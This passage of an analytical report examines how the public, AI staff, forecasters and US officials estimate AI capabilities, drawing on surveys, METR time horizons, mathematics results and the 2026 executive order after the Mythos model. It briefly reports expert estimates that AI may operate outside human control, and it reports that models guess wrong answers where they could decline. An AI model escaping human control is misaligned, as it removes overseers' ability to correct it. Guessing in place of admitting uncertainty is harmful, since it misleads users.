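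People can also fear AI more than experts do while expecting less of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. But it also reports that experts expect generative AI to assist with 80% of American work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%.

The 80% is probably a copying error. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), whose forecasts the Stanford report appears to use, gives 18% for the experts and 10% for the public. The public does expect less use of AI than experts do, but by 8 points instead of 70.

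### What AI can already do

In August 2026, researchers asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026) describes the method in detail. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could do at the time.

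This counts against the prediction that the people with the least exposure lag furthest behind. Anthropic's staff have about as much exposure as anyone could. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Most other Americans haven't experienced anything similar, so they may have learned from the news what the best models can do.

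The survey may also have missed the people whose ideas were most out of date. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left these answers out. The staff couldn't choose "don't know", although they could skip questions. The public sample came from an online panel that people join by choice, so it included nobody who doesn't use the internet. Weighting by age, education and income can't correct for that.

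The two groups could also agree and both be wrong. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A respondent who thought AI could already replace a skilled researcher at Epoch would have been wrong, even though these models do extremely well on benchmarks.

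The groups differed more about how much time AI saves. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of the staff. Both groups may be right, because they do different work and AI is especially useful for programming. Both could also be exaggerating, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did when they thought AI had sped them up.

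### Wrong answers and failed projects

The evidence that people overestimate AI mostly concerns its reliability. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with Theta, the fictitious chatbot that was wrong half the time, participants gave the same answer as Theta about three-quarters of the time. Even if they agreed with every correct answer, they must also have agreed with about half of the wrong ones. But they had little other information, and people who could search the web and cared about the answer might do better.

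Current models still give wrong answers when they could admit they don't know, some much more often than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

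Suppose a model knows the answers to 90 out of 100 questions. If it guesses on 59% of the rest, it will give about six wrong answers and decline to answer the other four. The user sees 96 answers, of which about 94% are right. The user could estimate the model's accuracy well and still not know which six answers to doubt. With a guessing rate of 4%, there would usually be no wrong answers. People who think chatbots admit when they don't know something are therefore nearly right about one leading model and badly wrong about another.

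A user who gets so many right answers also has little reason to give up a false theory of how the model works. This fits the prediction that people keep a useful theory even when it is wrong. So does the finding that regular chatbot users are as likely as everyone else to think chatbots look up answers in a database. But that survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether individual users kept the belief as they gained experience.

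AI agents also fail at many whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 met this standard on 41.3% of projects, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each met it on about 21%.

To conclude from these failures that people overestimate the agents, we would also need to know how many projects people expect them to complete. Someone who expects Fable 5.2 to fail most of them is right. The answer also changes quickly. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the index, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Anyone who decided then that AI couldn't do freelance work had good evidence, but would greatly underestimate the best agent now if they still believed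 it.

### Which country is ahead

Many people also seem to be wrong about which country has the most capable AI. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports a poll by the consultancy Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of the countries, including Canada, Britain and France, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability and innovation. Constantin also cites Stanford's finding that the top American models still led the top Chinese models on hard benchmarks, although the gap had shrunk to a few percentage points.

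If the respondents were thinking of the best models, most people in those 11 countries overestimated China relative to the United States. But the question also covered innovation, and they may have been thinking of how cheap and widely available Chinese models are, which Constantin suggests is what they had read about. The poll is weak evidence that people overestimate AI itself, because someone could put China first and still think neither country's models are much good.

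### Expectations for 2030

The public and Anthropic's staff agreed about the present but not about the future. In Sacher and colleagues' survey, 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The probabilities the two groups had in mind may have been much closer together than these shares. If people say they expect something when they think it has more than a 50% chance, and the probabilities in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, then average probabilities of 46% for the public and 70% for the staff would produce this result.

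The groups also gave very different answers about their own jobs. Employed Americans expected AI to be able to do an average of 28% of their work hours by 2030, while the staff expected 75%. Only 5% of American workers, but over half of the staff, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work. A nurse who says 20% and a programmer who says 80% could both be right, because their jobs differ. The question of whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 has the same answer for everyone, so it is better evidence of a real disagreement.

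The public's expectations were high by ordinary standards. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, and the median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, more than twice its usual rate. The median for the staff was 17.1%. But respondents didn't forecast growth themselves, and may never have considered what their answers implied about it.

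The two groups seem to disagree about AI rather than economics. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

### Informed people with a stake in the answer

Anthropic's staff know a lot about frontier AI, and some have seen models that nobody outside the company can use, but they are not neutral. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that "built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity". Employees who own shares benefit if investors expect rapid progress. People who expected slow progress would have had less reason to join a company founded on that fear, so many staff probably held their views before they saw any inside evidence.

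The staff's daily work is another source of bias. Someone who programs with AI all day sees it at its best, and may assume that it will soon be as good at other kinds of work. This would also be human projection, but from unusually good results.

Evidence from inside AI companies may not settle the question either. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the evidence that the company later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. We would expect less uncertainty if the internal results had given staff a clear answer.

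We therefore can't use the gap between the public and the staff to measure how wrong the public is. Outside experts have less to gain from rapid progress, and Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected much slower progress than the leaders of the top AI companies did. But experts can also be wrong, so the best test is to compare each group's forecasts with what happens.

### Eight-hour tasks by 2037

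The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel allows this comparison because it regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for precise forecasts. The experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at AI companies. Murphy and colleagues counted 339 experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the panel also has 60 superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier tournaments were very accurate.

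Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast how METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks would grow. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median answers:

| Forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

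When the survey opened, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the other two forecasts.

An 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes has to double about 1.4 times to reach eight hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which fits recent models. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours around late October 2026. At the slower rate METR first estimated in March 2025, about seven months per doubling, it would do so around late February 2027. Unless progress slows enormously, the public's median forecast is about ten years too late, and even the superforecasters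 were too cautious.

METR's latest update can't confirm the October date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours for public models, measured on a new and harder set of tasks. The models' 80% horizon must be shorter. METR has found that the two horizons grow at similar rates, which is a reason to expect that the 80% horizon has kept rising since May.

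The public's two forecasts fit together strangely. To go from 3 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2037, the horizon would have to double only about once every seven years. Even people who expect change to follow a straight line should have chosen an earlier date. A rise from 1.5 to 3 hours in just over eight months, continued in a straight line, reaches eight hours in the first half of 2029. The habit of expecting linear change therefore can't explain the public's answer by itself. (The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps no single person expected such a sudden slowdown.)

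Some people may have imagined a harder test than METR's. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can score the results. Eight hours is how long a skilled newcomer to the project would need, and someone who already knew it might finish much sooner. A person who pictured AI doing a colleague's whole working day, with its meetings and vague requests, could reasonably choose a date well after 2030.

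AI is still weaker at that kind of work. In November, METR added tasks in which models had to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as saying he isn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. The public's caution may therefore be more accurate for jobs in general than for the software tasks that the panel asked about.

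Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the public's lower forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other.

### A 10% chance that came true

The public and the experts made the same mistake on a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. That year, the panel's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to solve it, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

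In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026).

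The Brier score measures the error in a forecast like this one. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. If AI had not solved a problem in time, the 10% forecast would have scored 0.01.

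A score of 0.81 is bad, but a single forecast can't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated person would score 0.81 on one in ten of their 10% forecasts, and would average 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 over many of them.

The proof is still some evidence against the forecast. An event is six times as likely to happen if its real chance is 60% rather than 10%. Anyone who found those two estimates equally plausible in 2025 should now strongly favour the higher one.

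The forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040 score 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, but they should count as one surprise because a single proof settled all three. The 339 experts' errors weren't independent either. The second proof also adds less evidence than it seems to, because the advances that made one proof possible probably helped with the other.

Whether someone has underestimated AI also depends on how the question is worded. Metaculus (2024), a forecasting site, asks when an AI "operating independently" will settle a Millennium Prize Problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. As of June 2026, the median forecast of its 17 participants was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count under these rules because Alpöge guided the work, so someone who was far too sceptical on the panel's question could still be right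 about this one.

The panel's other mathematics forecast was also too low. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, grouped into tiers by difficulty. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier. Both groups had expected much lower scores even by 2030, and the public underestimated AI more than the experts did.

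These low forecasts, together with people's trust in wrong answers, match the prediction that people overestimate AI's reliability and underestimate its upper limit. But they can't show that the same person makes both errors, because they come from different groups. The panel's members forecast mathematics scores, while Chen and colleagues' participants answered questions with Theta.

### Who changed their minds

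The panel has also recorded how people's expectations change. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
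| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

The public's forecasts hardly changed during nine months of steady AI progress, as the prediction about slow change and sudden jumps implies. The superforecasters' forecasts changed more than five times as much. This could be because superforecasters follow AI news more closely, or because they are better at changing their minds, a skill that helped them qualify as superforecasters. Also, the question was about AI's effect on society, so someone could have noticed the models improving and still expected institutions to adopt them slowly. Averages can hide changes in opposite directions. Of all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by as much.

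The same prediction implies that beliefs should jump after a striking success, and Anthropic's survey happened to provide a rough test. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September 2026. Between 17 and 24 September, the polling firm Morning Consult asked another 7,613 American adults the August questions. Park reports that the share who expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. The growth rate implied by the median person's answers barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%.

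People's expectations rose most for the kind of achievement that had just been in the news. But the two surveys had different respondents, and there was no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the proof. A five-point rise is also small for such a famous problem. Over half of those who gave an answer still didn't expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

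## Do policymakers make the same errors?

American officials seem to make many of the same errors as the public when they rely on the same sources, but there is little direct evidence because researchers have rarely asked both groups the same questions about what AI can do. Most of the available evidence comes from hearings, surveys about regulation and the future, and an episode in 2026 when the White House changed its policy on testing new models.

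### Hearings about feeds and search

In April 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered questions from two US Senate committees. Senator Gary Peters said constituents feared that Facebook listened through their phones to choose advertisements, a folk theory that would explain why they saw advertisements for products they had just talked about. He asked whether Facebook did this, and Zuckerberg said no. Peters also asked about the transparency of Facebook's AI systems, a well-informed question for 2018.

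The best-known exchange from that hearing is less revealing. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook could sustain a business whose users don't pay, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." Many people took this as proof that Hatch was ignorant, but legislators often ask questions they know the answer to, so that the witness has to answer in public.

At a House Judiciary Committee hearing in December 2018, Representative Steve Chabot told Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he had searched for a Republican health care bill and found nothing positive until the third or fourth page of results. He asked whether this was just the algorithm or something more. Like the TikTok users who thought the algorithm suppressed people like them, Chabot may have noticed a real pattern but misjudged its cause. If most of the popular articles about the bill were critical, a search engine with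 no political rule would still have put critical articles first.

At the same hearing, Representative Zoe Lofgren asked why an image search for "idiot" produced pictures of Donald Trump. Pichai explained that the software matches search terms to web pages and ranks them using over 200 signals, such as relevance and popularity. Lofgren then jokingly asked whether that meant no little man behind a curtain was choosing the results.

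Some legislators at the hearings repeat folk theories and others ask good questions, but the hearings don't show how common either is. Legislators at a hearing are also speaking to voters, and people tend to remember the embarrassing clips.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share of officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. If the samples were random, the true rise was probably between 12 and 24 points. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

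Hatz and colleagues expect more jumps like this as AI advances. Their results fit the prediction that beliefs jump after a surprise, but we can't tell from two surveys a year apart whether beliefs jumped after ChatGPT or rose steadily. The researchers also asked about AI's effects and regulation, not about what AI could do. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but disagreed about policy, so we can't infer what officials believe about AI from the laws they support.

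Only 30% of these officials felt informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 52% did not. They seem more modest than the public in the 2026 Rutgers survey, most of whom claimed to understand the basics of AI. But someone could understand the basics and still feel unprepared to make policy.

### National security specialists

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed people who know much more about AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the responses of 111 national security practitioners and experts, 87% of whom had served in the US government. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, they answered more than 70 questions on subjects from AI timelines to nuclear weapons.

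The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The respondents' median forecast for its arrival was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. Their median forecast for superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains, was 2038, although 20 people thought AGI would never lead to it.

These specialists probably expect faster progress than the public. 63% of them expected AI to match humans in every domain by 2032. In Sacher and colleagues' survey, only 39% of the public expected that AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. That is arguably an easier test, though the date is two years earlier. The difference fits the prediction that officials reason like everyone else only if they have the same sources. Of the IST respondents, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they had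 much better sources than most people.

We can't yet tell whether their forecasts are accurate. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that the forecast dates are close to those of professional forecasters, and conclude that AI has made a leap large enough for different groups to notice. But people who work on AI policy may have read the professionals' forecasts, in which case the agreement adds little evidence.

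The specialists also estimated the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), written by one of the survey's leaders, describes respondents as "very confident" that this will happen, although at least half of them put the chance at 33% or lower.

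People may also have meant different things by "outside human control". Although 87% gave it at least a 10% chance, only 26% said the same of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Many must have pictured something much less deadly, such as people gradually handing over decisions and losing the ability to take them back.

Another result is less alarming than it sounds. The survey's foreword states that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111. Some of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their exact estimate of the risk could be slightly below the level they find acceptable.

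IST recruited through professional networks, and people who consider AI important were probably more likely to take part. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, whose *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The results therefore reflect the views of well-informed people with an interest in the subject and are a poor guide to what officials in general think.

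### Errors they saw in their colleagues

Almost all the specialists agreed that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others thought that leaders expected too much of systems that make frequent mistakes.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that the community both overestimates and underestimates AI. One respondent they cite made the same claim. Their other example is a comment that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to integrate into military equipment. Both errors reflect too much optimism about AI. The evidence that officials make errors in both directions is therefore thin, and it consists of people's opinions of their colleagues.

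The respondents' remarks about themselves are more useful for testing whether beliefs change suddenly. Several said their forecasts had shortened even over recent months. According to Mauro, the survey opened soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. These respondents may have been reacting to Mythos or revising their forecasts a little every month. Researchers would need to survey the same people again to find out.

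The specialists were also divided about whether reliable signs would precede AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. If the sceptics are right, even officials who pay close attention may have to change their minds suddenly.

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed a larger group, 350 foreign policy experts, about how AI and its governance would look in 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, report that only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. Similarly, 59% of IST respondents saw slow response as one of the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats. However, Brandt and Segal's summary gives no forecast for AGI, so we can't use it to check the 2032 date.

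Among their experts, 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would. Brandt and Segal think the first group expects progress to keep requiring enormous computing power, while the second expects breakthroughs that make it cheap. If so, people with similar jobs and probably similar sources made different forecasts because they had different theories of how AI improves.

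More than 70% of the experts thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. Their forecast of how governments would behave is similar to the prediction that people respond more to surprises than to steady progress.

### What members of Congress have said

In January 2026, someone tried to assess how seriously each member of Congress took AGI. One language model searched for each member's public statements about AI, and another scored them. The analysis identified about 20 members who took AGI seriously, and found no substantial statements about AI from another 151.

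This suggests that few members were talking about AGI at the time, but it can't show how many believed in it. A language model did the scoring, and some of its scores were generous. It counted one representative who had said only that AI would probably be among the most consequential technological changes of the century, which someone who thinks AGI is impossible could also say. The 151 members may have had views they never expressed or that the search missed. Members also say things to please voters, donors and party leaders.

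### Where officials get their information

Many officials use AI at work. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff from Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Six in ten used AI at least once a day. Asked what informs their perspective on a topic, 27% included AI, up from 17% in 2025 and about the same share as included experts or web searches. The question was about topics in general, so the answers don't show that policymakers learn about AI from chatbots.

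Policymakers still form an impression of what AI can do from their own use, much of which is ordinary office work. The most common uses in the Penta survey were background research (42%) and writing or editing documents (40%). The Washington Examiner describes a Senate committee aide who used ChatGPT to get through agency reports of 40 to 50 pages. Like people who mainly use AI to write emails, these officials may notice little of its progress.

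Some also use products that are restricted for reasons unrelated to capability. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, which is designed to refuse political requests, such as a request to criticise a party. An aide could mistake this rule for a limit on what AI can do. Even without the rule, the aide would learn little about the best models from using one product.

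Officials who want to learn more about AI often have to ask the companies that build it. Many of the IST respondents thought government lacks the expertise to evaluate AI independently. One warned that this could make policymakers "overly reliant on industry claims". A company may exaggerate its models' capabilities to attract investors, or play down their dangers to avoid regulation, so officials who rely on companies could make errors in either direction.

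Most of this evidence is American, but something similar may have happened in Europe. In a speech in May 2025, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that it now expected this in 2026. The forecast had moved forward by more than 20 years within one budget period. Scientists who asked her to withdraw the claim objected that it relied on statements by technology executives. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to check, so we can't say whether the executives misled her.

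### The White House before Mythos

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to give the government the results of their internal safety tests, on his first day back in office in January 2025. Weeks later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that success would depend instead on building AI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

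That August, the White House adviser on AI, David Sacks, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", referring to predictions that AI would escape human control or cause mass unemployment. He argued that the top models had similar scores, so no company was pulling far ahead, and that people still had to give models a lot of instructions and check their work (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*).

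Sacks was largely right about the products of the time, but his claim that AGI was overhyped doesn't follow from what those products could do. Having to check a model's work today is weak evidence of how capable models will be in two years. Competing companies can also all improve quickly at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Sacks was still warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race.

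### From alarm to an executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell responded by calling Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about the risk to banks (Bloomberg, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026).

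The same month, Vance held a call with the heads of leading AI companies. Sarkari Forms' *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, describes him as alarmed that models like Mythos could enable attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. A White House briefing had contributed to his concern. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as receptive to Bessent's worries about the financial system, although she was not usually involved in AI policy.

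By May, the White House was considering a formal process for vetting new models. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said nearly the opposite of what Vance had said in Paris, telling an interviewer that companies should release such models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)).

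Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him since the previous day. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Trump signed a weaker version of the order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) invites companies to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Participation is voluntary, and the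 order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* called the order a "watershed moment" and argued that capable models lead even opponents of regulation to regulate. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had little appetite to regulate AI. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) called the order "a small but meaningful shift".

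### A jump or steady learning?

The timing is consistent with officials changing their views suddenly after a surprise. More than a year of steady improvement in AI had not led the White House to check new models before release, but officials were discussing such checks within about a month of the Mythos announcement.

However, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said that, before Mythos appeared, officials were developing a framework for testing models used by government. Leading AI companies were also already submitting models to a government centre for voluntary testing. Mythos may have sped up plans that some officials already had and helped them win an argument inside the administration.

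Officials may also have changed their policy without changing their minds about AI. The midterm elections were approaching, and *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) adds in its headline that "much of MAGA favors AI regulation". Senator Ted Cruz had long dismissed the risks of AI, but after the order he urged Congress to "address catastrophic risk", a change that Transformer describes as falling in line with Trump.

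The best evidence that policymakers' beliefs changed is about Vance and Bessent. Vance sounded alarmed on a private call, where he had less reason to perform for voters. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent also worried privately about how slowly the government was moving. Sacks said he didn't consider Mythos an existential threat as long as people used such tools to improve their security. When reporters asked Trump about Wiles's meeting with Anthropic in April, he said, "I have no idea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says*, 2026).

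Mythos was real evidence, so a jump in belief after its release was not necessarily an error. Suppose that in January one official thought there was a 20% chance of such a model by the summer, and another thought there was an 80% chance. When Mythos appeared, the first had to move by 80 points and the second by 20. A large jump therefore shows that someone had considered the event unlikely, but as with the Millennium Prize forecasts, one surprise doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated.

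The officials also had little chance to learn gradually. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the policy commentator Dave Kasten points out that Anthropic released Mythos internally about a month before the government knew about it. This supports the earlier point that secrecy makes sudden changes of belief more likely, even among people who can call the heads of AI companies.

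The episode is therefore better evidence that beliefs jump after a surprise than that they follow progress steadily, at least for Vance and Bessent. It is weaker evidence about whether officials reason like the public, because these two had briefings that the public did not. They may also have changed their minds only about hacking, which is all the order's tests cover. If officials had concluded that AI in general was advancing faster than they had thought, we might expect the order to cover other fields where better models could be more dangerous, such as biology, unless its supporters left those out to get it signed.

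### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed another order telling federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. Officials are therefore supposed to use the same name for a program that sorts forms and for the world's most capable model.

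There is no direct evidence that using "Super Intelligence" in an official name will make officials overestimate AI. Hou and colleagues found little effect from words such as "think", but "Super Intelligence" also implies that the software is highly capable. The companion video in Chen and colleagues' experiment did change beliefs, but it argued a specific case for several minutes. Neither experiment tested an official name that people see every day, and officials may soon stop noticing what the words literally mean.

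A more predictable effect of the new name is that surveys will be harder to interpret. The IST respondents had a definition of superintelligence, and their median estimate for its arrival was 2038. If a future survey asks officials when superintelligence will arrive but doesn't define it, some may reasonably answer that their agency already uses it.

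## What happens to laws and public decisions when beliefs about capability are wrong?

The clearest example of a folk theory shaping a law is a 2021 Florida statute that tried to prohibit shadow banning. Overestimating or underestimating frontier AI could plausibly lead to bad decisions, but it is much harder to show that a wrong belief caused one, because officials also act for financial and political reasons, and people who agree about what AI can do often want different policies.

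### Florida's ban on shadow bans

Florida's legislature based Senate Bill 7072 on an explicit claim about feeds. The law's text, *Chapter 2021-32* (2021), states that platforms had "unfairly censored, shadow banned, deplatformed, and applied post-prioritization algorithms to Floridians". The claim resembles the Identity Strainer Theory of TikTok users who thought the algorithm held back people like them, but the legislators were mainly worried about conservatives.

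*Unlawful acts and practices by social media platforms* (Florida Statutes, 2025) defines a shadow ban as any action by a person or an algorithm to "limit or eliminate the exposure" of a user or post to other users. Read literally, this definition covers almost all ranking. If someone reads 100 of the about 1,700 posts that X's software considers for their timeline, the software has arguably limited the exposure of the other 1,600, and the law requires the platform to notify each Florida author in writing within seven days. The notice must include a thorough explanation of any algorithm that flagged the post. Users who don't receive a notice can sue for up to $100,000 per proven claim.

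Another provision forbids platforms to use "post-prioritization" on posts by or about political candidates. The statute defines this as placing material ahead of, below, or more or less prominently than other material. But every post in a feed is above or below another. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Robert Hinkle concluded that a platform could obey only by shutting down completely. The state replied that the provision only requires chronological order, although the text doesn't say so and a chronological feed also puts some posts below others.

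The theory behind the law also looks wrong about at least one platform. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that in 2023 X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional media. They cite an earlier study that found the algorithm had favoured right-wing material well before Elon Musk bought the company. These findings don't rule out bias in how platforms removed posts, or in how Facebook and YouTube ranked them. An algorithm that favours conservatives on average could also still demote a particular conservative's posts.

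It is less clear that a mistaken theory caused the law. Hinkle concluded from the governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks that they meant to curb a supposed liberal bias. Some may have believed in the bias, and others may have supported the law because the cause was popular. The theory's influence is easier to see in the law's wording, which treats ranking and punishment as nearly the same thing, as many users do.

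### Two theories in one lawsuit

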